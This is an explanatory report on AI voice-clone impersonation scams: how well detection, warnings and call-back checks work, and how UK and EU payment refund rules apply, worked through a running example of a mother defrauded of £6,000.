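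Researchers have run much larger trials on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to get people to click a link or give up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, for eight months and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. Some groups got a lesson when they fell for an email, and a control group got none. The trained employees' failure rate was lower than the control group's by less than two percentage points. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. Most people who reached a lesson spent a minute or less on it. Those who finished an interactive lesson did better later, but they had chosen to finish it and may already have been more careful.

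There is little reason to expect training against impersonation calls to work better than training against phishing emails, which has had two decades of commercial development. Employers can require their staff to take a course, but nobody can require the general public to do so. A grandparent may get only one impersonation call in a lifetime, which is too few to learn from. An email also gives its reader more time than a call does, and an address to inspect.

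Warning people takes less effort than training them. Erscoi and Kinnunen tested three kinds of cue. They told some participants that a malicious actor was targeting users and others that they were evaluating an exciting new technology. Before each clip they showed a picture, pleasant for some participants and unpleasant for others, to influence the listener's mood. They also labelled about half the clips, chosen at random, as coming from a verified source. None of the three cues on its own reliably changed how well people detected fakes. (All the participants knew that they were looking for fakes, which may have left little for a warning to add.) *SCRIPTMIND (2026)* describes an experiment closer to a real call. Participants watched a video of a phone scam in five stages, in which the caller claimed to have arrested a fraud ring, and different groups received different AI-generated alerts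 or none. An experiment like this can measure whether an alert makes people say they would hang up, but not whether they would do so if a relative seemed to be in danger.

A bank's payment warning is meant to make the customer stop and check, which they can do without hearing anything wrong with the voice. The failure of listening tests therefore does not show that payment warnings fail.

### Calling back

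Security specialists call this kind of check out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a different channel from the one it came by. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends it for companies, for example by calling a number that the firm registered in advance. The criminal then has to control two channels at once, so even a perfect clone doesn't help him if the mother rings her daughter's phone and the daughter answers. Calling back also takes little effort, and would probably be worth it in the earlier worked example.

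The case for verifying a caller's identity rests on reasoning and on what people say they do. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults (2025)* reports six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many already checked suspicious stories directly with a relative, and many had agreed code words with their families. One described escaping a recent impersonation attempt by asking a question about the family. Some participants pointed out that calling back is useless if the relative doesn't pick up. A competent criminal will plan for this by saying that the phone broke in a crash or that the police have taken it. Other participants doubted that they could fall for a cloned voice, and people who think that are unlikely to set up a code word.

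A code word works even when the daughter can't be reached, but both women have to remember it, possibly years later, and the mother has to refuse help to a crying caller who says she has forgotten it. A question about the family needs no preparation, but it is weaker if the answer is the name of a pet or a school, which the criminal may have read on the daughter's profile. Younger relatives had advised many of the focus group participants to avoid live conversations with unknown callers. That would stop a lot of fraud, but people could also miss calls from hospitals and delivery drivers, who ring from numbers they don't recognise.

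These habits are worth encouraging, but that doesn't mean the law should deny a refund to someone who neglects them. People call back when something seems wrong, and the listening experiments suggest that a good voice clone often sounds normal to them.

### People with fewer ways to check

Blind and low-vision listeners, who rely on hearing more than others do, detected fake voices with only about 50% to 60% accuracy in the two studies of them in Gohsen and colleagues' review. That is at the bottom of the usual range. Evidence on age is mixed. One study in the same review found that older listeners did worse, while Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age. People seem to be less accurate in languages they don't know. The Spanish listeners averaged 65.8% on Spanish clips and 55.2% on Japanese ones, which matters for a migrant who gets a call from someone posing as a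 bank or a tax office.

The larger difficulty for blind people is that they often cannot use other ways of checking identity. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision Americans, 11 of them totally blind, about proving their identity to government services. Many online systems ask users to photograph a document or hold their face inside a frame, and one woman was locked out of her benefits account because the software rejected every picture she took. Several participants relied on the telephone instead. One had heard AI imitations and could not tell them from the real people. She saw that voice checks might be the most exposed to AI, while visual checks remained unusable for her.

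Being unable to use secure systems also makes people expose more data. One interviewee described having to say her Social Security number aloud in a government office because she could not see the terminal's screen. Others handed documents and passwords to helpers. In early 2025, the Social Security Administration removed phone verification for many services to tighten its checks against fraud, then partly reversed the decision after protests.

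The interviewees were careful. One gave false answers to security questions because obituaries and public databases could reveal the true ones, and accepted the risk of forgetting them. Her family had agreed code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew, including a neighbour who lost $15,000. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and they were about government identity checks, not payments. But they do show why a single standard of care would be unfair, because instructions such as "look at the warning on your screen" and "ask for a video call" are useless for some customers, though reasonable for most.

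### Taking personal data back

The daughter can delete her own video in a few seconds, but she needs a legal right to make other organisations delete their copies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's version of it, she can ask an organisation to erase her personal data if, for instance, it no longer needs the data, it relied on consent that she has withdrawn, or it was processing the data unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about her request. It can refuse where, for example, freedom of expression or a legal obligation requires it to keep the material.

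She can also object to companies using her data. Companies that trade in personal data often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Once she objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh her interests, and it must always stop using her data for direct marketing. But she has to know which companies hold her data and send each one a separate request.

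California has tried to fix that last problem. Its Delete Act, passed in 2023, created a system through which a resident can send one deletion request to every data broker registered with the state, which takes much less effort than writing to hundreds of firms. The system opened to the public in January 2026. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect requests at least every 45 days, delete the requesters' data, and keep deleting any more they acquire about them later. However, the act doesn't cover platforms that got the data directly from the user. It also leaves out much publicly available information, such as government records and material people have made public themselves. The daughter's profile and her video may therefore not be covered.

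Removal is least effective against the sort of fraud in the example. The criminal needs one recording and a handful of facts, and anybody in the daughter's life can supply them: a cousin who films a wedding, an employer that puts staff on its website, a newspaper that prints her grandfather's obituary with the names of his family. The GDPR doesn't cover a relative who shares things in a purely private setting, because it exempts household activity. Nobody can remove data that criminals have already stolen, and organisations including the state of Texas, the bank Chase and the phone company AT&T had told one of Oommen and Sharma's interviewees about breaches. The daughter can't change her voice as she could a stolen password. Removal is more useful against bulk fraud, in which criminals buy lists of names and phone numbers and have no reason to search for any one person.

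Another approach is to leave the recording online and make it harder to clone. Protective tools add small changes to the sound that a listener barely notices but that mislead the part of a cloning system that works out what is distinctive about a voice, so the clone sounds like someone else. *CloneShield (2025)* describes one such tool, which performs strongly when its makers tailor it to a particular cloning system. The paper acknowledges that cloning systems differ in design and that companies keep many of them secret, which limits how far the protection carries over. It argues that a general solution would need the companies' cooperation.

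Criminals can also remove the protective changes from a recording before cloning the voice. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing removal methods, found that they undid a considerable part of the protection but left some distortion, and introduced a method that did better. People who use these protective tools are at a permanent disadvantage, because they have to choose their protection when they post, while a criminal can wait for a better way to remove it. The protection also doesn't help if a friend has posted an unprotected video, since a criminal can clone the voice from that instead.

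### A right to one's own voice and face

Legislators have begun to offer people who are imitated more specific help than data protection. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) covers 409 laws, proposals and policies on false and harmful information online, including 11 from 2016 and 71 from 2025. It finds that since 2023 new measures have turned increasingly towards remedies for victims, the labelling of content and the duties of platforms.

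The best-known proposal came from Denmark's government, which in 2025 proposed amending copyright law to stop people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would cover everyone, not only performers, and would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. In the US, Tennessee has protected a person's voice as property since July 2024, under a law that musicians had campaigned for.

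Such a right would help the daughter if someone posted a fake video of her. She could demand that the platform take it down without having to prove that it was sexual or had damaged her reputation. The right could also protect other people. If a fake advertisement showed a well-known broadcaster praising an investment, the broadcaster could have it removed before more viewers lost money.

Legal protections against imitations published online are a much worse fit for a cloned voice on a phone call. The call leaves nothing for a platform to take down, and a private conversation with one person is hard to describe as making something available to the public. A daughter whose voice is cloned also learns of the call too late and doesn't know whom to sue.

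The mother gets nothing from a likeness right, because nobody imitated her. Even if the police found the caller and the daughter sued him successfully, the damages would compensate the daughter for the use of her voice. To recover the £6,000, the mother would have to sue him for deceit herself, and he has probably spent the money.

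## What happened when the UK made payment firms refund victims?

Before October 2024, British banks had to refund most unauthorised payments, but a customer who had approved a payment to a criminal had no general right to a refund and depended largely on her bank's goodwill. The consumer group Which? complained formally to the authorities about this in 2016. A group convened by the Payment Systems Regulator later wrote a voluntary code, which took effect in May 2019. Many of the big banks signed it, promising to refund victims unless an exception applied, for instance because the customer had not taken enough notice of warnings.

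By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant payments. Its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to authorised payment scams in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the regulator. (The 17% leaves out TSB, a bank that never signed the code but had a refund guarantee of its own. With TSB included, the figure is 48%.)

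Victims whom the code did not help could sue their bank, but the Supreme Court ruled out most such claims in July 2023, in *Philipp v Barclays*. In 2018 criminals posing as investigators had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 of their savings to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have seen the signs of fraud and stopped the payments. The court disagreed, ruling that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions, and that if the customer has clearly given the instruction herself, the bank does not have to ask whether it is wise. Judges in some earlier cases had expected banks to stop suspicious payments, but the Supreme Court said those cases were about agents, such as a director who empties his company's account. An agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for, whereas Mrs Philipp had full authority over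 her own money. The court let her pursue only a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the payments once it knew about the fraud.

The judges thought Parliament and regulators should decide who bears such losses. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make firms refund victims.

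### The refund rule and the mother's £6,000

The refund rule has applied since 7 October 2024. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities when a criminal deceives them into sending money by Faster Payments, the system that carries most instant bank transfers in Britain. The Bank of England made a similar rule for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments such as house purchases. A payment qualifies only if it goes to a UK account that the victim does not control. Disputes with a genuine seller about poor goods or late delivery don't qualify, and neither do payments for something unlawful.

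The sending firm normally has to refund the victim within five business days and then recovers half from the receiving firm. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The customer has 13 months from the payment to report the scam.

Customers must also meet the standard of caution. They have to take account of relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's requests for information and, where required, agree to a police report. Customers who fall short lose the refund only if the firm proves gross negligence, which means a serious degree of carelessness. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to customers whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, if that vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam.

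The mother in the running example fits the rule because she is an individual and her money went from one British bank to an account she does not control at another. If her bank applies no excess, she gets back £6,000 and each bank bears £3,000. If it applies the full £100, she gets back £5,900 and each bank bears £2,950. Her claim doesn't depend on showing that either bank missed a warning sign, or on anyone identifying the tool that cloned the voice. The banks will probably not recover much from the criminal. Frontier Economics found that sending firms got back 16% of the value of refundable claims.

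Suppose her bank had warned her about criminals who pose as relatives, and she had paid anyway. The bank could try to refuse the refund on the grounds of gross negligence, but she would have a good defence, because she was frightened and had just heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice. If she had dementia, the bank might not be able to apply the standard of caution to her at all.

Her bank would also owe her nothing under the rule if the criminal had given her the details of a Spanish account or told her to send the money to a cryptocurrency exchange. Nor would the rule apply if the mule account were at her own bank, because a transfer within one bank doesn't travel over Faster Payments. Mrs Philipp would not have qualified, because her money went abroad. Her £700,000 loss was also more than eight times the cap, but more than 99% of refundable claims are below that £85,000 limit.

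### How the evaluation worked

Frontier Economics studied the rule between September 2025 and June 2026. The regulator required 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments, to supply monthly data. The consultants also received 15 responses to a voluntary survey and interviewed 25 organisations, including payment firms, consumer groups and sellers of fraud-detection technology. They compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. They treated the months in between as a transition, because firms knew about the coming rule by December 2023 and some had started to prepare.

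The consultants dated each scam by when the victim paid. Some victims take a long time to realise they have been scammed, so many scams from the previous summer had not yet been reported when the firms handed over their data in December 2025. To compare periods fairly, the consultants measured losses using only scams that victims had reported within six months. In 2023, these made up 80% of the reported value. The other 20% includes many investment scams, and the evaluation can't show whether those became more or less common.

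The rule took effect for every firm on the same day, so the consultants had no control group of similar firms outside it. They used contribution analysis, in which researchers set out each step by which a policy is supposed to work, check whether each step happened, and look for other explanations. Other things changed at about the same time. Confirmation of payee, the name check on payments, spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had used it since 2020. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, a new law gave firms more time to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent.

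### Losses fell in the first year

The value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the first year than in 2023, after an adjustment for the summer months, when losses always peak. Customers were sending more money overall, so losses per £1 million sent fell further, from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to about 34,700, and started to rise again in the spring of 2025. The new cases were mostly small, such as payments for goods that never arrived.

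The fall is far too large to be chance variation from month to month, but that doesn't show that the rule caused it. Differences between firms are better evidence. Before the rule, a firm that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds, so the firms with the most mule accounts stood to lose the most under it. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut them at all.

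Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the rule, because firms with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve afterwards and firms with weak controls had more room to catch up. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their size, as the best, a gap that is hard to attribute to one bad year. The interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. A firm that had stayed outside the voluntary code said its chief executive reviewed its fraud controls because of the rule. It then built new detection models, began to hold risky payments before releasing them, and lost about half of what it had forecast.

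For firms that had belonged to the code, the incentive to stop customers sending money to criminals changed much less. The equal split may even have weakened it, because a bank that used to bear the whole cost of a refund can now reclaim half from the receiving firm, so it saves less by preventing each scam. Former members told the consultants that the rule had mostly sped up work they were already planning, and that its clearest effect was on their checks for mule accounts.

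The evaluation also covered a gentler policy, under which the regulator has published figures since October 2023 on how much fraud the largest banking groups have and how much they refund. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that badly ranked firms lost more customers, as they would have if customers had behaved like Shavell's well-informed diners. Most firms used the figures only to compare themselves with rivals.

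### Why the banks' figures show a rise

The 19% rise in authorised scam losses that UK Finance reported for 2025 seems to contradict the evaluation, mostly because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figure includes payments that victims made long before the refund rule. One claims company's data suggest that victims of investment fraud take 18 months on average to report it. When the consultants regrouped their own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly matched.

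On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance (2026) replied that grouping scams by payment date gives an incomplete picture because it misses frauds that victims discover late. It gave the example of romance scams, in which victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise. This is a fair criticism of the £73 million as a measure of all fraud, and Frontier Economics accepts the limitation. But it does not rule out a fall in the frauds that victims discover quickly.

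The time lag explains much less of the increase in 2026. UK Finance's members recorded 138,345 cases in the first half of the year, 25% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter. About 69% were purchase scams. People usually notice within weeks that a parcel hasn't come, so nearly all of those payments must have happened under the refund rule. However, UK Finance's count includes international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover. The regulator's figures, which exclude those payments, are steadier. Firms closed about 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Most likely, losses dropped when the rule came in and have not kept falling since.

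### How much of the money comes back

Several refund rates are in circulation, and they differ because each divides the refunds by something else.

| Refund rate | Source and period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, up from 54% | Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | All confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments, including many that firms don't have to refund |
| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | The value of claims that firms accepted as refundable |
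| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator's announcement of July 2026 | Claims "in-scope of the policy" |
| 65% | UK Finance, January to June 2026 | All authorised scam losses at its members, including international and business payments |

Frontier Economics' 65% figure is the best measure of whether victims as a group are better off, because the consultants could calculate it the same way before and after the rule. It shows a real but moderate improvement of 11 percentage points.

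Firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims they accepted as covered by the rule, or £316 million over 18 months. The rest includes money that firms may keep back, such as the excess, losses above the cap and individual payments they rejected within an accepted claim. But the firms themselves decide which claims are refundable, and the regulator has no data from receiving firms to check those decisions. Customers made 438,300 claims in those 18 months and firms treated 301,500 as refundable, so the 88% leaves out nearly a third of claims. Some of those were disputes with real traders, which the rule doesn't cover.

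The 97% is harder to interpret because the Payment Systems Regulator gave it in its response to the evaluation without explaining the calculation. It may be the share of claims left after the 3% that firms refused because the victim had not been cautious enough. It does not mean that victims get back 97% of what they lose to scams.

Refunds also vary a great deal between firms. Former members of the voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. Firms record their data differently, and some have many customers who lose money through cryptocurrency exchanges, so differences in how generously firms treat the same claim explain only part of the gap. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others never refused any on that ground. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. Those outside the code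 applied the excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for former members. At four firms, between 4% and 13% of claims led to a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, compared with the usual 1% or 2%.

The mother's chance of a refund therefore still depends partly on her bank. The rule clearly covers her payment, so she is better placed than someone who sent money to an exchange. But one bank might treat her panic as a reason to refund her, while another might refuse because of the warning on her screen.

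### Carelessness and false claims

Before the rule took effect, some people in the industry predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers reckless. No evidence found so far supports this prediction, but the evidence against it is weaker than the regulator suggests.

The regulator relies on the share of claims that firms refuse because the customer was not careful enough. In the evaluation, this was about 3% by value and 4% by number. In the first quarter of 2026 it fell to 2%, or about 1,700 claims. But the refusal rate counts only carelessness that firms can prove, and several firms told the consultants that they found the standard of caution hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. The rate also would not change if customers became somewhat more careless without reaching gross negligence.

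Low public awareness of the rule is a better reason to think moral hazard was small in the first year. In a survey in January 2025, three months after the rule took effect, only 24% of consumers knew it existed, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. People who have never heard of a right to a refund can't be relying on it. But this doesn't show that moral hazard will stay small in later years, when more people will know about the rule.

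Purchase scams, where moral hazard should show up early, have grown. The growth is equally consistent with customers taking more chances and with criminals moving to small sums that banks are less likely to question. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations. A researcher could do so by presenting the same doubtful offer to customers who know about the rule and customers who don't, then comparing their responses.

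False claims also look rare. Firms rejected 0.2% of claims as false, or 0.5% by value. A few firms suspect that such claims have become more common but say they lack the evidence to refuse them. The true figure is presumably higher, because a customer who conspires with the owner of the receiving account would be hard to tell from a genuine victim. But it would have to be many times higher to threaten the scheme.

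### Where some of the fraud went

Criminals can respond to stronger checks on British transfers by asking for the money in another form. Losses on international payments from personal accounts were stable between 2020 and 2023, then nearly tripled, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing suggests displacement, in which fraud moves to payments that a rule does not cover. Most of the people the consultants interviewed believed this was happening, but nobody could say how much of the increase the refund rule had caused.

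Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, according to an estimate scaled up from 13 firms. The link to the rule is weaker here because these losses were already rising in spring 2023, before the regulator had settled the rule's details, and cryptocurrency was becoming more popular anyway. Many of these payments also start as ordinary transfers over Faster Payments, so the data behind the 21% fall already include them. The increase in international payments is separate from those data and should be counted against the fall.

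Displacement can also happen inside a firm. Some firms told the consultants that their work on authorised scams had taken staff and money away from their defences against other fraud, while others said it had improved those defences.

The criminal who rings the mother would find it harder to switch to another kind of payment. He has an hour before she reaches her real daughter, and talking a frightened woman through opening an account at an exchange takes longer than reading out a sort code. Switching is probably easier in investment fraud, where the victim expects to deal with exchanges and foreign firms. This is a guess, because the figures don't break the increase down by the story the criminal tells.

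### Was the rule worth its cost?

The consultants estimated that the rule added £44 million to £56 million a year to firms' costs, excluding refunds. About three-quarters of this went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reports. They subtracted these costs from the £73 million fall in losses to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. The calculation leaves out refunds because a refund moves a loss from the victim to the firms without reducing it.

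The evaluation also gives a second figure of £73 million, for the yearly gain to consumers. This consists of £39 million from higher refund rates and £34 million from prevented scams that firms would not have refunded under the old arrangements. The gain to consumers equals the fall in losses because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud, which left total refunds unchanged. Adding the two figures together would count the same gain twice.

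Different assumptions could turn the estimated net benefit into a loss. The estimate credits the rule with the whole fall in losses, as does the regulator's announcement, but the evaluation concludes only that the rule was a key driver and caused the fall at least partly. The rule covers its measured costs only if it caused at least 60% to 77% of the fall. The consultants also tried adding £18 million, on the assumption that scams still to come to light had fallen in line with the rest, and subtracting £39 million, as if the rule had caused the entire increase in international scams. Together, these adjustments give a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. None of these figures include the nuisance of delayed payments to honest customers, which the regulator had predicted would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the original estimate would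 give a result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

The consultants argue, however, that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, so the true benefit is larger. This is plausible, since RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, cites a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports to the national fraud service that identified AI as an enabler. But that increase may have started from a very low base, and total consumer losses were falling slightly before the rule, from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023. The calculation also leaves out distress. There were about 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85% of victims in the regulator's survey described long-term effects. Valuing each avoided scam at even £500 would add about £17 million to the benefit.

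The firms' refund bill didn't go up under the rule, which suggests that the rule did more than refund victims. Firms that had never paid for incoming fraud started looking for mule accounts, as the theory of liability predicts. Critics still describe the rule as an expensive way of giving people their money back. UK Finance says that refunding victims "is not stopping fraud", which is true in the sense that a great deal of fraud remains. The financial case for the rule is positive on the central estimate and close to zero on the pessimistic one. The case for protecting victims is stronger, since they clearly gained on either estimate.

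The cost falls unevenly on firms. The yearly refund bill fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another. For most, the change was less than 0.5% of revenue, but three had larger increases, one of them 2.6%. The consultants found no sign that firms had left the market because of the rule, though a year is a short time to judge that. Some in the industry worry that firms will drop riskier customers.

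### Who else has a reason to act

Liability has made anti-fraud technology easier to sell. Of the 23 firms that supplied data, 12 said they had used outside companies to analyse customers or transactions since 2023. The founder of one fraud-technology company told the consultants that British refund liability now features in pitches to investors as a reason to back such products. Several payment firms said they had planned to buy this technology anyway, so the rule seems mainly to have brought purchases forward.

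This demand comes from payment firms, which want tools that work on payments. The company whose software cloned the daughter's voice pays none of the £6,000, and neither does the platform that hosted her video or the network that carried the call. Many interviewees in the evaluation objected that the rule gives only one part of the chain a financial incentive to prevent fraud. UK platforms have separate duties to deal with fraud, but they don't have to contribute to this refund. The consultants were not asked to compare the refund rule with alternatives, so their results can't show whether a pound of liability would prevent more fraud at a bank or at a platform.

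No other country required refunds for these scams when Seers wrote about the British figures for Reuters in 2026, although the EU has agreed a narrower right to refunds. Other governments therefore have only the UK's example to learn from, and the UK has a few very large banks and a single dominant system for instant transfers.

### What may change

The terms described above still apply but are under review. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with any changes to follow within six months. The regulator intends to consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution, disputes with traders and payments between a customer's own accounts. It also plans to propose collecting annual data on the platforms and services criminals use to reach victims. The government wants to merge the regulator into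 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms more broadly, but the merger needs an act of Parliament, according to the *Payments Forward Plan* (2026).

The 13-month limit is also under discussion. If investment victims take 18 months on average to report, many will lose their right to a refund before they realise they have been defrauded. The evaluation could not measure this because its data end after the rule's first year, before any victim had reached the limit. Payment firms have an interest in keeping the limit, and Which? has urged the regulator not to let industry pressure weaken the protection.

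The definition of a scam creates a newer problem. Under the regulator's wording, which Frontier Economics quotes, a criminal must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money. RUSI asks who should bear the loss when the criminal deceives an AI agent that makes payments for its owner. If the mother had given such an agent access to her account and the cloned voice had persuaded it to pay while she slept, no consumer would have been deceived, and it is unclear whether the rule would require her bank to refund her.

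## What does the EU's new payment law change?

Under the UK's refund rule, it doesn't matter whether the mother's caller posed as her daughter, her bank or the police. The EU Payment Services Regulation will give consumers a narrower right to a refund, which applies when a criminal poses as their own bank. The bank will sometimes be able to recover that money from an online platform that left fraudulent content up. The mother paid because she thought her daughter was hurt, so this right doesn't cover her, although a few other articles of the regulation might.

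### What customers can claim today

The second Payment Services Directive of 2015 still governs these losses. It requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if a thief used her stolen card or login details, and the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. The directive gives her very little protection if she approved the payment herself, even if someone deceived her into doing so.

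In a Polish case, a bank refused to refund a fraud victim it considered grossly negligent. She was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she typed in her login details, and the thief moved about €700 out of her account. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 15 October, explains that a bank must refund the customer first and can then try to reclaim the money, but has to prove gross negligence. It may hold back the refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer herself committed fraud and tells the authorities why. The court reasoned that if banks could also hold back refunds over suspected negligence, customers would have to pay to sue for money the law says they should have at once.

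The new regulation undoes part of this. Article 56 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), the final compromise text, gives a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence up to 15 business days to investigate, after which it must either refund the customer or justify its refusal. A customer in the Polish woman's position could therefore have to bring the case herself. But the bank must ask for her account of events before it decides against her, and a record that someone entered the right security codes won't necessarily prove that she approved the payment or was careless.

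### When the new law will apply

Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, reached a political deal on the regulation in November 2025. Parliament's economic affairs committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to its voting records, as reported in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The committee backed the text again on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to hold the final vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

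Even if Parliament votes yes, nothing will change for customers straight away. The Portugal Brief says the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its name-check rules after 27 months. If the law is published early in 2027, most of it will apply from around the end of 2028. *Ue*, an Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor newswire report on the Council's vote, gives a slightly earlier range of 18 to 21 months after publication.

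### Refunds for calls from a fake bank

Article 59 applies when a criminal impersonates a consumer's payment firm, uses a communication channel "attributed to" that firm, and manipulates the consumer into making a payment. The firm must refund the full amount, with no excess and no upper limit. Unlike the UK rule, Article 59 protects only consumers, so it does not cover small businesses.

The customer must notify her firm and report the fraud to the police without undue delay once she realises what has happened. The firm need not act on a notice that arrives more than 18 months after the payment. Once it has the notice and the police report, it has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, whereas British firms normally have five. The police report probably discourages some false claims, but it is also an obstacle for people who find official procedures difficult. The regulation encourages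 banks to help vulnerable customers with the report but doesn't require them to.

A firm can refuse if it proves that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The recitals, the paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and guide courts in reading it, describe gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness". The factors they list include how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same trick before, and whether she ignored a specific warning. A convincing voice clone should therefore count in her favour. But these factors don't bind courts, and according to the recitals, member states interpret gross negligence very differently, so two people who fell for the same call could get different decisions in different countries.

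The table applies the new law to variations on the mother's call.

| What the criminal does | Specific right to a refund? |
|---|---|
| Poses as her daughter, and she sends the money | No |
| Poses as a police officer, and she sends the money | No |
| Clones a bank employee's voice and makes her phone show the bank's number | Yes, unless she was grossly negligent |
| Clones a bank employee's voice but rings from an unknown mobile | Doubtful |
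| Poses as her daughter, obtains her security code and makes the transfer himself | Yes, unless she was grossly negligent |

It is doubtful whether the refund right covers a call from an unknown mobile number, because of the wording about communication channels. The recitals extend the right to copies of a bank's website or app, but contain nothing comparable for a phone number that has no connection with the bank. A sympathetic court might decide that a number is "attributed to" the bank if the caller persuades the customer that it is. The more literal reading covers a poor imitation from the bank's real number but not a perfect one from a stranger's number, which is hard to defend if the aim is to protect people from convincing deception.

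### Could another article help the mother?

The mother's lawyer might argue that she never truly authorised the payment. One recital gives this some support, since it states that manipulation can affect "the integrity of the consent" and that courts should consider the conditions in which a customer agreed. However, the same recital states that not every fraudulent payment should be refunded, and Article 59 describes payments to a fake bank as authorised. A payment induced by a fake daughter is presumably authorised too. The mother would be better off if she had given the caller her security code, because Article 49 treats a payment that a thief makes with fraudulently obtained credentials as unauthorised.

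Name checks offer little more protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number on euro transfers. The regulation extends this check to all credit transfers and requires a refund if a bank's failure to run it properly leads to a defective payment. That would help the mother if the bank's system had wrongly reported a match, but not if the caller gave her the mule's real name or she saw a mismatch warning and paid anyway.

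Article 65 is more promising. The sending bank must suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it lets such a payment through, even a grossly negligent customer bears none of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently. The bank must prove that it complied. But it must also carry out proper payment orders, and under the article an unusual payment alone is not enough to justify suspicion.

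Article 83a requires payment firms to share data when they have good reason to suspect a customer of fraud, so a report to one bank should more often reach others. The mother's bank saw a large payment to an account she had never used, and would argue that this was merely unusual. That argument would be much weaker if another victim had already reported the mule account.

It is also unclear whether a bank "has" reasons to suspect fraud when the signs are in its records but its software misses them. If it doesn't, a bank with poor software could escape liability where a bank that ignored an alert would have to pay. The text refers to information "available to" the firm, which favours the mother, but courts will have to settle the point. They will also have to allow for the speed of instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds, so software has to decide without asking her anything.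 For slower transfers, the bank must try to contact the customer when it suspends a payment.

The receiving bank also has duties. Article 69 allows it to hold back and return money it has objective reasons to think is fraudulent, and requires it to do so when those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". An account that several victims had reported might meet that standard, but a new account with one surprisingly large deposit probably would not. If the receiving bank breaks this duty, the payer must not bear the loss, although the article doesn't specify which bank must reimburse them.

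Unlike the UK, the EU won't automatically split refunds between the customer's bank and the receiving bank. The customer's bank can recover money from another payment firm only if its liability for the refund is attributable to that firm, so a receiving bank that met its duties should owe nothing.

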